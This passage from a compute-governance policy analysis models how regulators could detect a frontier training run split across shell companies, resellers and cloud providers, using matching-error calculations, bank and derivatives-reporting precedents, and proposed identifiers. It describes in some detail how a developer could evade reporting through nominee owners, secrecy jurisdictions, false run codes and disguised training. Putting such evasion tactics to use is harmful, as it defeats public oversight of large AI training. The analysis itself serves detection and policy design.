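| Network addresses that the machines exchange data with | Both take part in one job | Many customers download from the same websites | Send the data through intermediate servers |

The payment source may be the strongest evidence of a match among ordinary business records. Suppose 200 pairs of customers in the pool are separate companies with the same developer behind them. If half of these pairs pay from the same bank account, and only one in a million unrelated pairs does, then a shared account alone makes a pair 89% likely to be a true match. With the ratio of 1,000 used earlier, a shared director alone makes a pair 1.6% likely to be one.

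If Lowmere has its own account, though, the provider sees only Lowmere's name on the payment. Officials would need legal authority to ask the bank where the money came from, but tracing it back one transfer would probably lead them to Aster.

Contact details and login addresses are easy to change, but the developer has to keep them separate for the whole run. An engineer who logs in to Lowmere's account from Aster's office, or sends a support request from the wrong email address, creates a link. Over several months and four providers, somebody may well make a mistake like this.

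The data that the machines exchange, by contrast, can help show whether customers are working on the same run. They could connect Kestrin's machines to Aster's even if Kestrin never names its client, and could show that Vantrel's machines are working on Aster's model. Even if the developer hides the final destination, two customers that send large amounts of data to the same obscure server would deserve a closer look.

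Collecting such records for every cloud customer would be a serious intrusion, so a pool should include only very large accounts. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing providers' lists, would work much better for network addresses than for company names.

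## How matching errors affect the detection of split training runs

Officials who link nine records out of ten correctly may still miss more than a quarter of split training runs, because they have to link several records before the total reaches the threshold. Wrong links make unrelated companies look like one large developer. The effect of each error depends on how the developer divided its purchases and how many honest customers the records include.

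### What a missed link costs

Officials find Aster's run of 12.0 × 10^25 FLOP only if they link its three largest purchases to Aster. These were made by the subsidiary (4.5 × 10^25), the reseller (3.5 × 10^25) and the shell company (2.5 × 10^25). If officials miss any one of the three, the total they attribute to Aster stays below the threshold of 10.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose officials have a 90% chance of attributing each purchase correctly, and errors are independent. The chance of attributing all three correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. On average, officials would attribute 10.8 of the 12.0 to Aster, which is over the threshold, but they would still miss the run 27% of the time.

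Assuming an equal chance for all three is also optimistic. The subsidiary has Aster's name and would report its parent. Officials can see the reseller's client only if someone reports it, and the shell company's owner may be hidden. If the chances are 95%, 60% and 40%, officials find the run only 23% of the time. Raising the subsidiary's chance to 100% would increase that to only 24%, but doubling the shell company's chance to 80% would increase it to 46%.

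These figures assume that every purchase is in the pool, providers report the compute correctly, officials add nobody else's purchases to Aster's total, and officials investigate whenever a total reaches 10.0.

Now suppose Aster makes twelve purchases of 1.0 each. Officials can miss two, and the total they attribute to Aster will still reach the threshold. If p is the chance of attributing each purchase, the chance of attributing at least ten is 66p^10(1 − p)^2 + 12p^11(1 − p) + p^12.

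| Chance of attributing each purchase | Aster's original four purchases | Twelve purchases of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |
| 80% | 51% | 56% |
| 70% | 34% | 25% |

Dividing the run more finely helps Aster only when the matching is poor. To find the run, officials must attribute at least ten-twelfths of its compute, or about 83%, to Aster. With many small purchases, the share they attribute will be close to p, so they will nearly always find the run if p is well above 83% and nearly always miss it if p is well below.

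The size of the run matters just as much. If Aster made fifteen purchases of 1.0 instead of twelve, officials with a 70% chance of attributing each purchase would find the run 72% of the time, up from 25%. If a run of 10^27 FLOP were split into twenty purchases of 5.0, officials would find it 93% of the time even with only a 20% chance of attributing each purchase, because any two purchases reach the threshold.

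Heim and colleagues also point out that a new generation of models has typically needed about ten times the compute of the last one, so if that continues, a developer would have to spread each new run over many more providers to stay unnoticed. But more efficient training helps the developer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, in a year Aster could train an equally capable model with 4.0 and would not need to split the run.

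Officials could also widen the margin by counting more of the developer's work. Casper and colleagues would include trial runs and versions the developer later abandons. If that doubled each of the twelve purchases to 2.0, officials would need to match only five of them, and a 70% chance of matching each one would let them find the run 99% of the time. But honest developers' totals would double too, and a government that raised the threshold to spare them would lose most of the gain.

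### When one owner hides several records

The calculations so far assume that missed matches are independent, but one hidden fact can cause several misses at once. For example, if one person secretly owns six shell companies, officials may not link any of them until they learn her name, which can let them link all six.

The next table uses the twelve purchases of 1.0 again. In each row, officials are equally likely to identify each owner or separate buyer, and identifying an owner reveals all of that owner's purchases.

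| Who is behind the twelve purchases | Run found if each chance is 90% | Run found if each chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate buyers | 89% | 25% |
| One owner with three, nine separate buyers | 85% | 32% |
| Four owners with three each | 66% | 24% |
| Two owners with six each | 81% | 49% |
| One owner with all twelve | 90% | 70% |

Four owners with three purchases each are the worst case for officials who match well, because missing any one owner leaves the total at 9.0. A single owner is the best case, especially for officials who match badly, because they need only one successful match.

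For the original four purchases, if officials have a 90% chance of finding each of the three that matter, they find the run between 70% and 90% of the time. The rate is 70% if they never miss two at once and 90% if they always miss all three together. If the chances are 95%, 60% and 40%, the range is zero to 40%. The figure of 23% assumes that the misses are unrelated. Without that assumption, the only certain conclusion is that officials can't find the run more often than they find the shell company.

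### What a wrong link costs

In the earlier matching example, a pool of 5,000 customers had about 12.5 million pairs, and wrongly matching one unrelated pair in 100,000 produced 125 wrong links. If a program also finds 180 of the 200 true matches, 125 of its 305 links (41%) are wrong. At half an hour per link, one person could check them all in about four weeks.

Most wrong links would not cause a false alarm, because most customers are too small. As an invented example, suppose 4,000 of the customers bought 1.0 each, 800 bought 3.0 each and 200 bought 7.0 each. A wrong link reaches the threshold only if it joins a 7.0 customer to a 3.0 customer or to another 7.0 customer. If wrong links fall at random, that happens for 1.4% of them, or about two of the 125.

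But wrong links aren't random. If 40 shell companies share a formation agent and each bought 1.0, a program that merges them creates an imaginary developer with 40.0, four times the threshold. The same error could also hide a real developer. If the program puts Lowmere Fourteen in the agent's group instead of Aster's, the false merge also causes a false split, and Aster's total drops to 9.5, below the threshold.

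The harm from wrong links also grows faster than their number, because the links start to join up. With 125 random links among 5,000 customers, nearly all the resulting groups are pairs. With 1,250, the average customer is grouped with one unrelated company. At about 2,500, which is one wrong match per 5,000 pairs, the groups begin to merge into a single huge one, and the totals become meaningless. The tolerable error rate therefore falls as the number of customers grows. With 50,000 customers, this merging would begin at one wrong match per 50,000 pairs.

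A false merge subjects an innocent company to an inquiry into a connection that doesn't exist. The company may have to show officials its contracts, investors and perhaps training plans to prove that it has nothing to do with the other company. The other company may be a competitor, so officials have to be careful about what they reveal when they ask. If the provider suspends the account in the meantime, leaving 2,000 H100s idle at $2 an hour each costs $96,000 a day. It would be fairer to leave accounts running until a person has checked the link.

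### Where to start a review

Officials could look at any group of linked customers whose total comes close to 10.0, even if it falls short. This would make up for some missed links but cause more false alarms. The next table uses the invented customer sizes and leaves out Aster's joint venture for simplicity.

| Total that starts a review | Reviews Aster's four purchases (chances of 95%, 60% and 40%) | Reviews twelve purchases (70% each) | False alarms caused by wrong links | Single customers already over the limit |
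|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 23% | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 57% | 72% | 10 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 73% | 99% | 3 | 200 |

Lowering the limit from 10.0 to 8.0 adds about eight false alarms and more than doubles the chance of noticing Aster, which seems clearly worth it. If the pool contains one hidden run, only about one review in 18 would concern it, compared with one in nine at the higher limit. That is tolerable if a review starts with only a few questions.

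At 5.0, the 200 largest customers all need a review, even without any links. Wrong links that involve them therefore add no new cases, which is why the number in the fourth column falls. Officials would find more split runs, but they would spend most of their time on companies that are simply big.

Officials would also have more work to do after starting a review. If they have linked the subsidiary and the reseller, they have accounted for 8.0 and still need to find the shell company. However, they would know to ask Aster, which would have to answer truthfully or lie.

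The alternative, leaving the limit alone and loosening the matching, is usually riskier. Ten times as many wrong matches would mean 1,250 wrong links and about 18 false alarms with the limit at 10.0, before counting the larger groups those links create.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposed two ways to monitor customers below the threshold. Providers would share information on customers approaching it, and every six months they would tell the US government how much compute each region was buying. The regional figures need no matching, and a sharp rise could reveal a country making heavy use of split purchases. They would not reveal a single run like Aster's, because its 12.0 is about 0.15% of the 7,800 that all the customers in the example buy.

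### How American banks add up cash deposits

American banks have faced both kinds of error since 1987, when the Treasury began requiring them to add up related cash transactions. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in either cash in or cash out during one business day. It then files a currency transaction report with the Treasury's FinCEN.

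The rule covers all of a bank's domestic branches but not other banks. Someone who deposits $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day triggers no currency report at either. If a bank notices transactions and suspects they were deliberately split, it generally has to file a separate report on suspicious activity if they add up to at least $5,000.

A money-transfer company asked FinCEN about a case that is more like pooled compute reports. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two of the company's agents on the same day, to send to the same person. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. Whoever holds the pooled compute reports would be in the company's position, provided that the records showed it was the same customer.

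Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), a bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even when one person owns them all. The bank can drop the presumption if the facts show that the businesses don't operate separately. FinCEN's examples are companies with the same employees and address, a company whose account repeatedly pays another's expenses, and company accounts that repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses.

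In FinCEN's example, companies A and B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. An employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day. The bank has already decided that the two companies are not independent, so it files one report for $11,000 that names both.

This would be a good starting point for a compute pool, because it prevents officials from merging every company that an investor owns. It would also give the right answer for Aster, which is not independent of the shell company because it pays the shell company's bills and its engineers run the shell company's machines. However, a bank can see money move between two accounts it holds, while Aster's purchases are with different providers in different countries. FinCEN also asks banks to rely on what they learn in the ordinary course of business, which is too weak a duty for finding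 customers who hide.

Once a bank decides that two businesses belong together, it combines their transactions from then on. That works for a daily total, but officials who link two compute buyers partway through a training run would also have to include their earlier purchases.

The banks' experience with false merges is discouraging. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that banks interpret the rules differently. Some record who brought in the cash for transactions of $500 or more, while three large banks don't record it below $10,000. One large bank described combined reports with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region. Officials at two federal law-enforcement bodies told GAO that large combined reports can join unrelated transactions, making the money harder to follow.

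Investigators open reports with many parties more often than others, but this may be because a report with 750 names turns up in more searches, not because it is better. Similarly, a falsely merged group in a compute pool would keep matching new records and attracting attention.

Law-enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5.4% of the currency reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the annual number of reports by at least 90%. Banks filed 20.5 million currency reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds and may take into account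 how long a bank has known its customer.

A pool with 5,000 customers would not produce an unmanageable number of such reports, so low limits are more practical for compute than for cash. GAO's survey also suggests that account numbers are more useful to collect than industry codes, since about 94% of agencies use the account number at least occasionally, while about 75% rarely or never use the industry code.

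### Runs split across sites and runs moved in turn

A developer can split a training run in two basic ways. In a parallel split, several sites train the same model at the same time and exchange updates. In a sequential split, the developer starts training the model with one provider, then moves the partly trained model to another. The two methods may use the same amount of compute but leave different evidence.

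A model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If sites training it in parallel exchanged the whole model every 38 minutes, as often as the INTELLECT-1 machines synchronised, each would send about 9,000 terabytes in four months. If four providers ran the job one after another, the developer would move the model three times, for a total of 6 terabytes. Real systems compress the updates or send more than the bare model, but the difference would still be large. Network traffic can therefore help officials link the parts of a parallel split, but for a sequential split they depend almost entirely on knowing that the customers are the same.

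The counting period also matters in the sequential case. Suppose Aster trains at a steady rate from September to February. A pool that resets each January would record 8.0 in one year and 4.0 in the next. A rolling total avoids this, but the longer its window, the more honest customers it flags. A company that uses a steady 0.6 a month for small jobs reaches 7.2 in twelve months and 10.8 in eighteen.

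Eighteen months is still a reasonable choice. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer will train for longer, because the model would be out of date by then, and say that a typical run takes about 100 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

Seferis and Fist have the most detailed proposal for detecting divided runs. A provider first checks each job against limits on total compute, speed and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, one that exceeds some counts as potential training, and one that exceeds none is dismissed. They suggest a compute limit of 10^24 at this stage, a hundredth of the legal threshold of 10^26, so that the provider doesn't dismiss the parts of a split run before anyone adds them up.

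For each customer separately, the second step adds up jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. The customer needs an inspection if the total compute or the combined speed is too high. Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch every method they consider, unless the parts of a model can train almost independently.

The conclusion depends heavily on the procedure examining one customer at a time. It starts from a customer's identity, which Seferis and Fist assume providers have established and can share. If Aster's buyers have four identities, the procedure runs four times and never adds their compute together.

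The speed limit partly makes up for this. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 2,100 H100s running at half their rated speed. If Aster's run lasts four months, all four of its buyers exceed the limit, and officials would inspect each of them without having linked any.

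The speed limit would trigger a great many inspections. In the example pool, the 200 largest customers would exceed it even if they spread their use evenly over a year. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training, and few companies to be able to afford it. But hosting one part of a split run takes far less capacity, so more providers could do it.

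A part of a split run also stands out less every year. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so in under two days the site could do all the computation that Lowmere bought.

### Training across distant sites in 2026

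A parallel split is becoming technically easier, mostly because honest developers want to use scattered chips and keep training when some of them fail. For example, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method in which groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and send pieces of it to a central program, which merges them without waiting for slow or broken groups. The resulting models performed about as well as those from standard training.

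In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent failures, a training run split across sixteen groups of chips spent 86% of the allotted time on useful work, against 40% for a single group. The real experiments used thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) says the method works with internet-scale bandwidth and trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation did. It can also combine different generations of chips.

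Matching errors can cause false alarms as well as missed runs. Seferis and Fist thought that a training job exchanging data with the outside world would be suspicious in itself. If large companies routinely train across several sites, that traffic becomes normal, and officials will need to know who is at each end of it.

Training on machines scattered across the open internet is much further behind. The largest such runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Import AI (2026), a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts that at about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. The compute used in these runs was growing by a factor of 20 a year, compared with 5 at the frontier. At those rates, they would take about five years to catch up with the frontier but less than two to reach a fixed threshold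 of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI doubts that the enormous resources this would take will be available.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a more recent example, an early run by the company Macrocosmos to train a 100-billion-parameter model on single chips around the world. The run reached roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

Slower training makes a developer easier to find if providers estimate FLOP from chip-hours. At 65% of normal speed, Aster would have to rent about 50% more chip-hours, and its recorded total would be 18.5 instead of 12.0. The subsidiary and either the reseller or the shell company would then together reach the threshold, so the chance of finding the run would rise from 23% to 72%. But Aster would probably lose much less than 35% of its speed, because it rents large clusters at a handful of sites.

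That arrangement is also closer to what big developers may do openly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. The most pessimistic view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

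### What power and chip data can add

When records don't identify a customer, physical measurements may still show what its machines are doing, because training differs measurably from running a finished model. In training, after the model processes a batch of data in a forward pass, a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Running a finished model needs only forward passes.

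Seferis and Fist's method depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains why this matters for split runs. If customers can make training look like something else, the totals will omit it, however good the matching is. But cloud customers have fewer ways to cheat than data centre owners, because they control their own software but not the hardware or the system underneath.

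Electricity meters could help detect training runs without anyone having to trust the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training steps in a facility's power use. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

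Only one of eight ways to hide training worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale tests, hiding also required 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. With that increase, Aster's compute would rise from 12.0 to at least 23, and any two of its three largest purchases would exceed the threshold.

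A meter can't show whose run it measures, or whether training at two sites belongs to one run or two. But it can reduce wrong matches by narrowing the set of customers to compare. Suppose meters show that only 1,000 of the pool's 5,000 customers are training large models. If officials compare only those customers with each other, they have about 500,000 pairs to check instead of 12.5 million. At one wrong match per 100,000 pairs, that gives about five wrong links instead of 125.

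They would also lose some true links. With a 96% chance of recognising the training at each of the three sites that matter, the chance of finding Aster falls from 23% to 20%. Removing 120 wrong links is worth that loss, and officials could use some of the time they save to look harder for the owners of shell companies. The result is less certain for a customer that rents part of a large site, because Kimpson and colleagues tested power measurements for a whole facility.

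Some evidence can identify several buyers at once, which avoids multiplying the chances of matching each one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting against hidden distributed runs. An engineer who worked on Aster's run could name all four buyers, and an accountant who traced Lowmere's funding might find the payments to the other three in the same ledger.

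## Requiring identifiers by law: derivatives reporting and a compute equivalent

Officials can add up one company's purchases if the same LEI appears in every report, but most companies get an LEI only when a rule requires it. Financial regulators have the longest experience with such rules. They wanted to add up each firm's derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed that firms should report these trades to trade repositories, databases regulators can search.

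In the European system, 184,000 companies and other parties reported derivatives in 2025, and about 35.6 million positions were open on an average day, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026). A pool of compute customers would be tiny by comparison, but it would have many of the same problems.

### How two reports describe one trade

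Suppose a German bank and a French fund agree on an interest-rate swap, and each reports it to a different repository. Each report contains both parties' LEIs, the terms of the swap and a Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI), a code for that one trade. One party creates the UTI by adding a reference of up to 32 characters to its own 20-character LEI, then sends it to the other party to use in its own report. Two firms can't create the same UTI by accident, because their LEIs differ.

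The legal entity identifier (LEI) lets a regulator find all of a bank's trades. The unique transaction identifier (UTI) shows when two reports describe the same swap. Without the UTI, a regulator who found two reports of a $10 million swap between the same parties couldn't tell whether the parties had agreed on one swap or two.

In 2013 an industry group suggested starting the code with only characters 7 to 16 of the LEI, because many firms' computer systems had room for only ten characters there. Two firms whose LEIs matched in those positions could then have issued identical codes. The international standard now uses the whole LEI.

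Repositories check the reports in two steps. They first find both reports of a trade, which is called pairing, and then compare their contents, such as the price, amount and dates, which is called matching. Paired reports can fail to match, for example because they give different amounts.

### The "no LEI, no trade" rule

Many governments only encouraged companies to get a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) counted 101 rules that mentioned the LEI, of which 49 required some or all of the companies they covered to have one. The others made it optional or asked for it only if a company already had one. The review concluded that compulsory rules had driven the LEI's growth, and that companies were much less likely to get or renew one without them.

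The best-known compulsory rule, which people in the industry call "no LEI, no trade", took effect in the EU on 3 January 2018 and covers trading in shares, bonds and derivatives. McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed* explains that an investment firm may not provide a reportable service to a legal entity until that client has given it an LEI. This applies wherever the client is based, even if its own country doesn't require LEIs.

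The number of LEIs nearly doubled in 2017 to about 953,000, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q4 2017* (2018). GLEIF had forecast 710,000. Issuers assigned 77% of the year's new codes in the last three months, including more than 10,000 a day on the busiest days in December. New registrations then fell to 167,353 in the first quarter of 2018, according to GLEIF's blog.

Many companies still missed the deadline. Two weeks before the rule took effect, ESMA announced a six-month transition period because some investment firms would not get LEIs from all their clients in time. ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) confirmed that the period would not be extended, since many more clients by then had LEIs. The threat of losing service evidently worked, but regulators first had to give firms and their clients more time.

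*The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports a more recent example from India, whose central bank made the LEI compulsory in March 2026 for everyone in the financial markets it regulates. The number of Indian LEIs grew by 7.1% in the following quarter, compared with 3.0% worldwide.

### How many reports pair and match

Even with the codes, many reports could not be matched. In early 2021, about 47% of open derivatives in the EU, some 20 million, were unpaired, according to A-Team Insight. ESMA puts the share of unpaired reports at about 30% in mid-2024 and 10–12% at the end of 2025. The improvement is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because new reporting rules and a common file format came in during 2024.

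Matching is harder. *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* reports that only 40% of reported swaps matched properly, an older figure that the trade publication Risk.net obtained through a freedom of information request. In late 2025, about 28% of reports on securities financing, in which firms lend cash or securities against collateral, were unpaired. At least half did not match on the loan, and about 65% did not match on the collateral.

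Much of the improvement in derivatives reporting came from regulators contacting firms. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. Fines probably played a smaller part, since national authorities imposed only €90,000 in fines for derivatives reporting in 2024. Contacting firms is slow because two conflicting reports don't show which firm made the mistake, so officials may have to question both, sometimes in different countries.

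A smaller share of reports should stay unpaired in a compute pool, since it would have few enough contracts for officials to follow up every unpaired report. Unpaired reports also do less harm than one might expect from the high rates. If Kestrin reports selling 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to Aster and Aster's own report has a mistyped contract code, officials still know from either report that Aster bought the compute, but they could count it twice.

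### What kept regulators from combining the data

In 2014, the FSB compared three ways to combine data from the world's trade repositories, described in Finextra's *FSB report explores aggregation of OTC trade repository data*. A central database could hold a copy of all the data, a central system could find and combine data on request while leaving it in the repositories, or each authority could collect raw data from the repositories itself. The FSB considered the LEI and a common transaction code critical for all three.

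Most governments then introduced reporting, but they did much less to combine the reported data. The FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2018) found comprehensive reporting rules in 21 of 24 member jurisdictions. Authorities in Hong Kong, India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore each relied on a single local repository and took no data from foreign ones. A 2015 FSB review, quoted in Markets Media's *Legal barriers hinder trade reporting data*, described a global system as only a possible future decision, and none seems to have followed.

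The obstacles were often legal. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) found that Mexican secrecy law prevented full reporting even if the client consented. Reports from Saudi Arabia to a foreign repository needed official approval. China had no legal framework for giving foreign authorities access to its repository, although it had signed an agreement with Hong Kong's monetary authority.

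Five jurisdictions, including the United States, let firms hide the other party's identity in some reports, mostly because foreign law forbade them to disclose it. This typically affected 5% of trades or fewer. That may be tolerable for measuring risk in a whole market, but a developer who wanted to hide a split training run could choose to buy compute through a company in a country whose secrecy laws prevent disclosure.

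The common transaction code also took a long time to adopt. American regulators introduced an early version in 2012. Hong Kong planned to adopt the international version in September 2025, which would bring it into line with the United States, the EU, Japan and other large markets (Subramanian, 2025, *HKMA's Trade Reporting Rewrite*).

A compute pool could avoid some of these delays by settling who may see the data before it collects any. Cloud contracts could also include the customer's consent to disclosure. The FSB accepts that approach for derivatives, where a client can consent once to the reporting of all its future trades. Consent would not be enough in a country whose secrecy law overrides it, as Mexico's did.

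### The American decision on a common identifier

In the United States, the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 required financial regulators to adopt "a common nonproprietary legal entity identifier" for companies that report to them (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). Nine agencies chose the LEI in a joint rule that took effect on 1 October 2026.

The rule doesn't yet require any company to get an LEI. The SEC notes that existing reporting duties stay the same until the agencies take further action. Under FDIC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), seven of the nine agencies must write their own rules, which have to take effect within two years of the joint rule. An agency can use a different identifier if the LEI is not feasible or would cause too much disruption, and it can ease the requirements for smaller companies.

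This helps a compute pool mainly by making the LEI more familiar. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips, is not one of the nine agencies. The Act's wording would also need to change, because it covers "all entities required to report", which in compute reporting would usually be the cloud providers. A law that copied the phrase would require Amazon to have an LEI, but not Lowmere Fourteen, Aster's shell company. The European trading rule is a better model because it covers the clients named in the reports.

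### The argument for "no LEI, no compute"

The argument for a similar rule in compute has five steps:

1. Few customers buy enough compute to matter.
2. An LEI costs very little compared with their contracts.
3. Providers can refuse to serve customers who don't have one.
4. If every report includes LEIs, officials can join the reports.
5. The joined reports reveal the developer.

The number of customers the rule covers depends on its threshold. If an LEI were compulsory only for purchases above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could avoid the requirement by making smaller purchases. At 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, the rule would cover anyone who spent more than about $1.1 million on H100s at $2 an hour. That could include many companies that never train a frontier model, but the burden on each is small, and Europe's derivatives rules already cover 184,000 parties. Aster would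 need to divide its run among more than 120 companies to stay below 10^24 FLOP, since purchases by the same company would count together.

The fee of $50 to $100 is trivial for a customer with a million-dollar cloud contract. The FSB heard complaints that companies pay for the LEI while regulators and large banks get most of the benefit, but that objection carries little weight for a fee this small relative to the contract. Delay is a stronger objection, since many companies missed the European deadline. However, customers usually arrange large orders well in advance, and an issuer normally needs no more than a few weeks to issue an LEI. A provider could also apply for the customer, with the customer's explicit permission.

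Refusing service works only where the law requires it of providers. The European rule covers foreign clients of European investment firms, but a client can avoid it by using a firm elsewhere. If country C stayed out of the pool, Lowmere's purchase of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be missing from the records. Even perfect matching would then give Aster a total of 9.5, below the threshold of 10.0.

Governments that control chip exports could put pressure on country C by licensing sales only to data centres that collect their customers' LEIs. The United States already asks for the names of some remote users before it licenses chips for China. Such a licensing condition would not cover chips already abroad, or chips made in a country that stays out of the pool. If China did not join, for example, the pool could count the compute that Chinese developers rented from providers in member countries, but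 not what they rented at home.

Chinese customers raise another difficulty, because almost none of China's LEIs are up to date, although according to the FSB, companies had renewed 57% of the Chinese LEIs due for renewal by January 2019. A lapsed LEI can still be used to join reports. But if a company changes its name after its LEI lapses, an issuer might not recognise the company and might give it a second LEI, which would be a false split.

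The best way to keep LEIs current is to make renewal a condition of service. In 2019, fewer than 1% of the LEIs in European derivatives reports had lapsed, although the overall renewal rate was only 52% in the UK and 76% in Germany. Companies kept their codes current when they had a duty to report. The European trading rule is weaker because investment firms don't have to make sure that clients renew. A compute rule should require a current LEI when an account opens and every year after that.

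The last step of the argument fails because each of Aster's four buyers would have its own valid LEI, even if Lowmere were only a month old. Joined reports show how much each legal entity bought, but not who directed the work.

The rule would still be useful because it would tie every declaration about parents, owners and end users to a specific company. The LEI record also shows when a company first got its code, so officials could look more closely at very large orders from companies with new codes, although many of these companies would be honest start-ups. Officials would need more than an LEI in each report to find Aster, though.

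### Three additions to the LEI

Each of these additions would link something that the LEI leaves unconnected.

| Addition | What it links | Who must cooperate | How officials might notice a false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run identifier | All purchases for one run | The developer, buyers, resellers and providers | Machines listed under different runs exchange large amounts of data |
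| Chip serial numbers in a registry | A contract and the machines that served it | Chip makers, data-centre owners and providers | One chip appears in two places, or its hours don't fit the reported compute |
| Verifiable LEI (vLEI) | A report and the person who signed it for a company | GLEIF, credential issuers, companies and their signatories | The signature is invalid, or the signatory no longer has authority |

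A training-run identifier could work much like the UTI. Before placing the first order, the developer would create the identifier by adding a reference code to its own LEI. Each buyer would give the identifier to its provider, and each reseller would get it from its client and pass it on. If one contract covered several runs, the customer would have to say how many chip-hours went to each.

If everyone were honest, this would be the most useful field in the record. It would link all four of Aster's purchases without investigating who owns the buyers. It would also prevent false merges, because a contractor that trains three models for three clients would report three codes, and officials wouldn't mistake the work for one large run. If a company were sold halfway through a run, the code could stay the same.

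The comparison with derivatives fails when people lie. The two parties to a swap usually have opposing interests, so each has a reason to keep an accurate record of what the other owes. Aster's buyers all work for Aster, so they could easily agree to report two false run codes instead of the one true code, and their reports would still pair and match.

Network traffic might expose the lie if the sites train together, but probably not if they train one after another. To cover that case, the developer should also have to declare which earlier run produced each run's starting model. An inspector who found that a supposedly new run had begun with a half-trained model would then have evidence of a false declaration. Without an inspection, officials would probably need a whistleblower to discover the lie.

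A chip registry would not depend on the developer's honesty, because the manufacturer would list each chip and its buyer, the data-centre owner would confirm where it went, and the provider would record which chips served each contract. Printed serial numbers can be copied, but H100s also contain a cryptographic key that lets remote software verify the chip's identity.

These records would limit how far a provider could understate a purchase. Lowmere's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 4,800 H100s running for four months at half their rated speed. If the provider reported only half as much compute, officials could ask why the customer had needed so many chips for so long. Serial numbers would also reduce double counting, because officials could see that a provider and a reseller listing the same chips for the same dates were reporting the same capacity.

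But the registry would identify machines, not users, so a reseller would have to record which client used which chips and when. Kestrin could record the chips and times accurately and still list the client under a false name.

The vLEI makes it harder to use another company's LEI. GLEIF authorises certain organisations to issue digital credentials. An issuer checks a company's LEI and the identity of its representatives, then gives the company a credential. People who act for the company, such as its finance director, can get credentials linked to the company's. When the finance director signs a report, the recipient's software checks the signature, follows the chain of credentials back to GLEIF and checks that none has been revoked.

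A valid signature shows that the report came from someone with authority to sign and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. Lowmere's nominee director could get a credential and sign a false statement about who owns the company, though his signature would make it hard for him to later deny making the statement.

### A sample record for Aster's four purchases

Suppose all three countries adopt the LEI rule and the three additions. Aster declares a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, and gives it the code R1. It buys the remaining 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP through Lowmere, whose nominee director claims to own the company and declares a separate run, R2. Everything else in the record is accurate. A question mark means nobody has verified the entry.

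| Field | Who fills it in | Aster Cloud Operations | Kestrin Hosting | Lowmere Fourteen | Vantrel Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI and registration number | Customer | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Signatory, with vLEI | Customer | Finance director | Sales director | Nominee director | Managing director |
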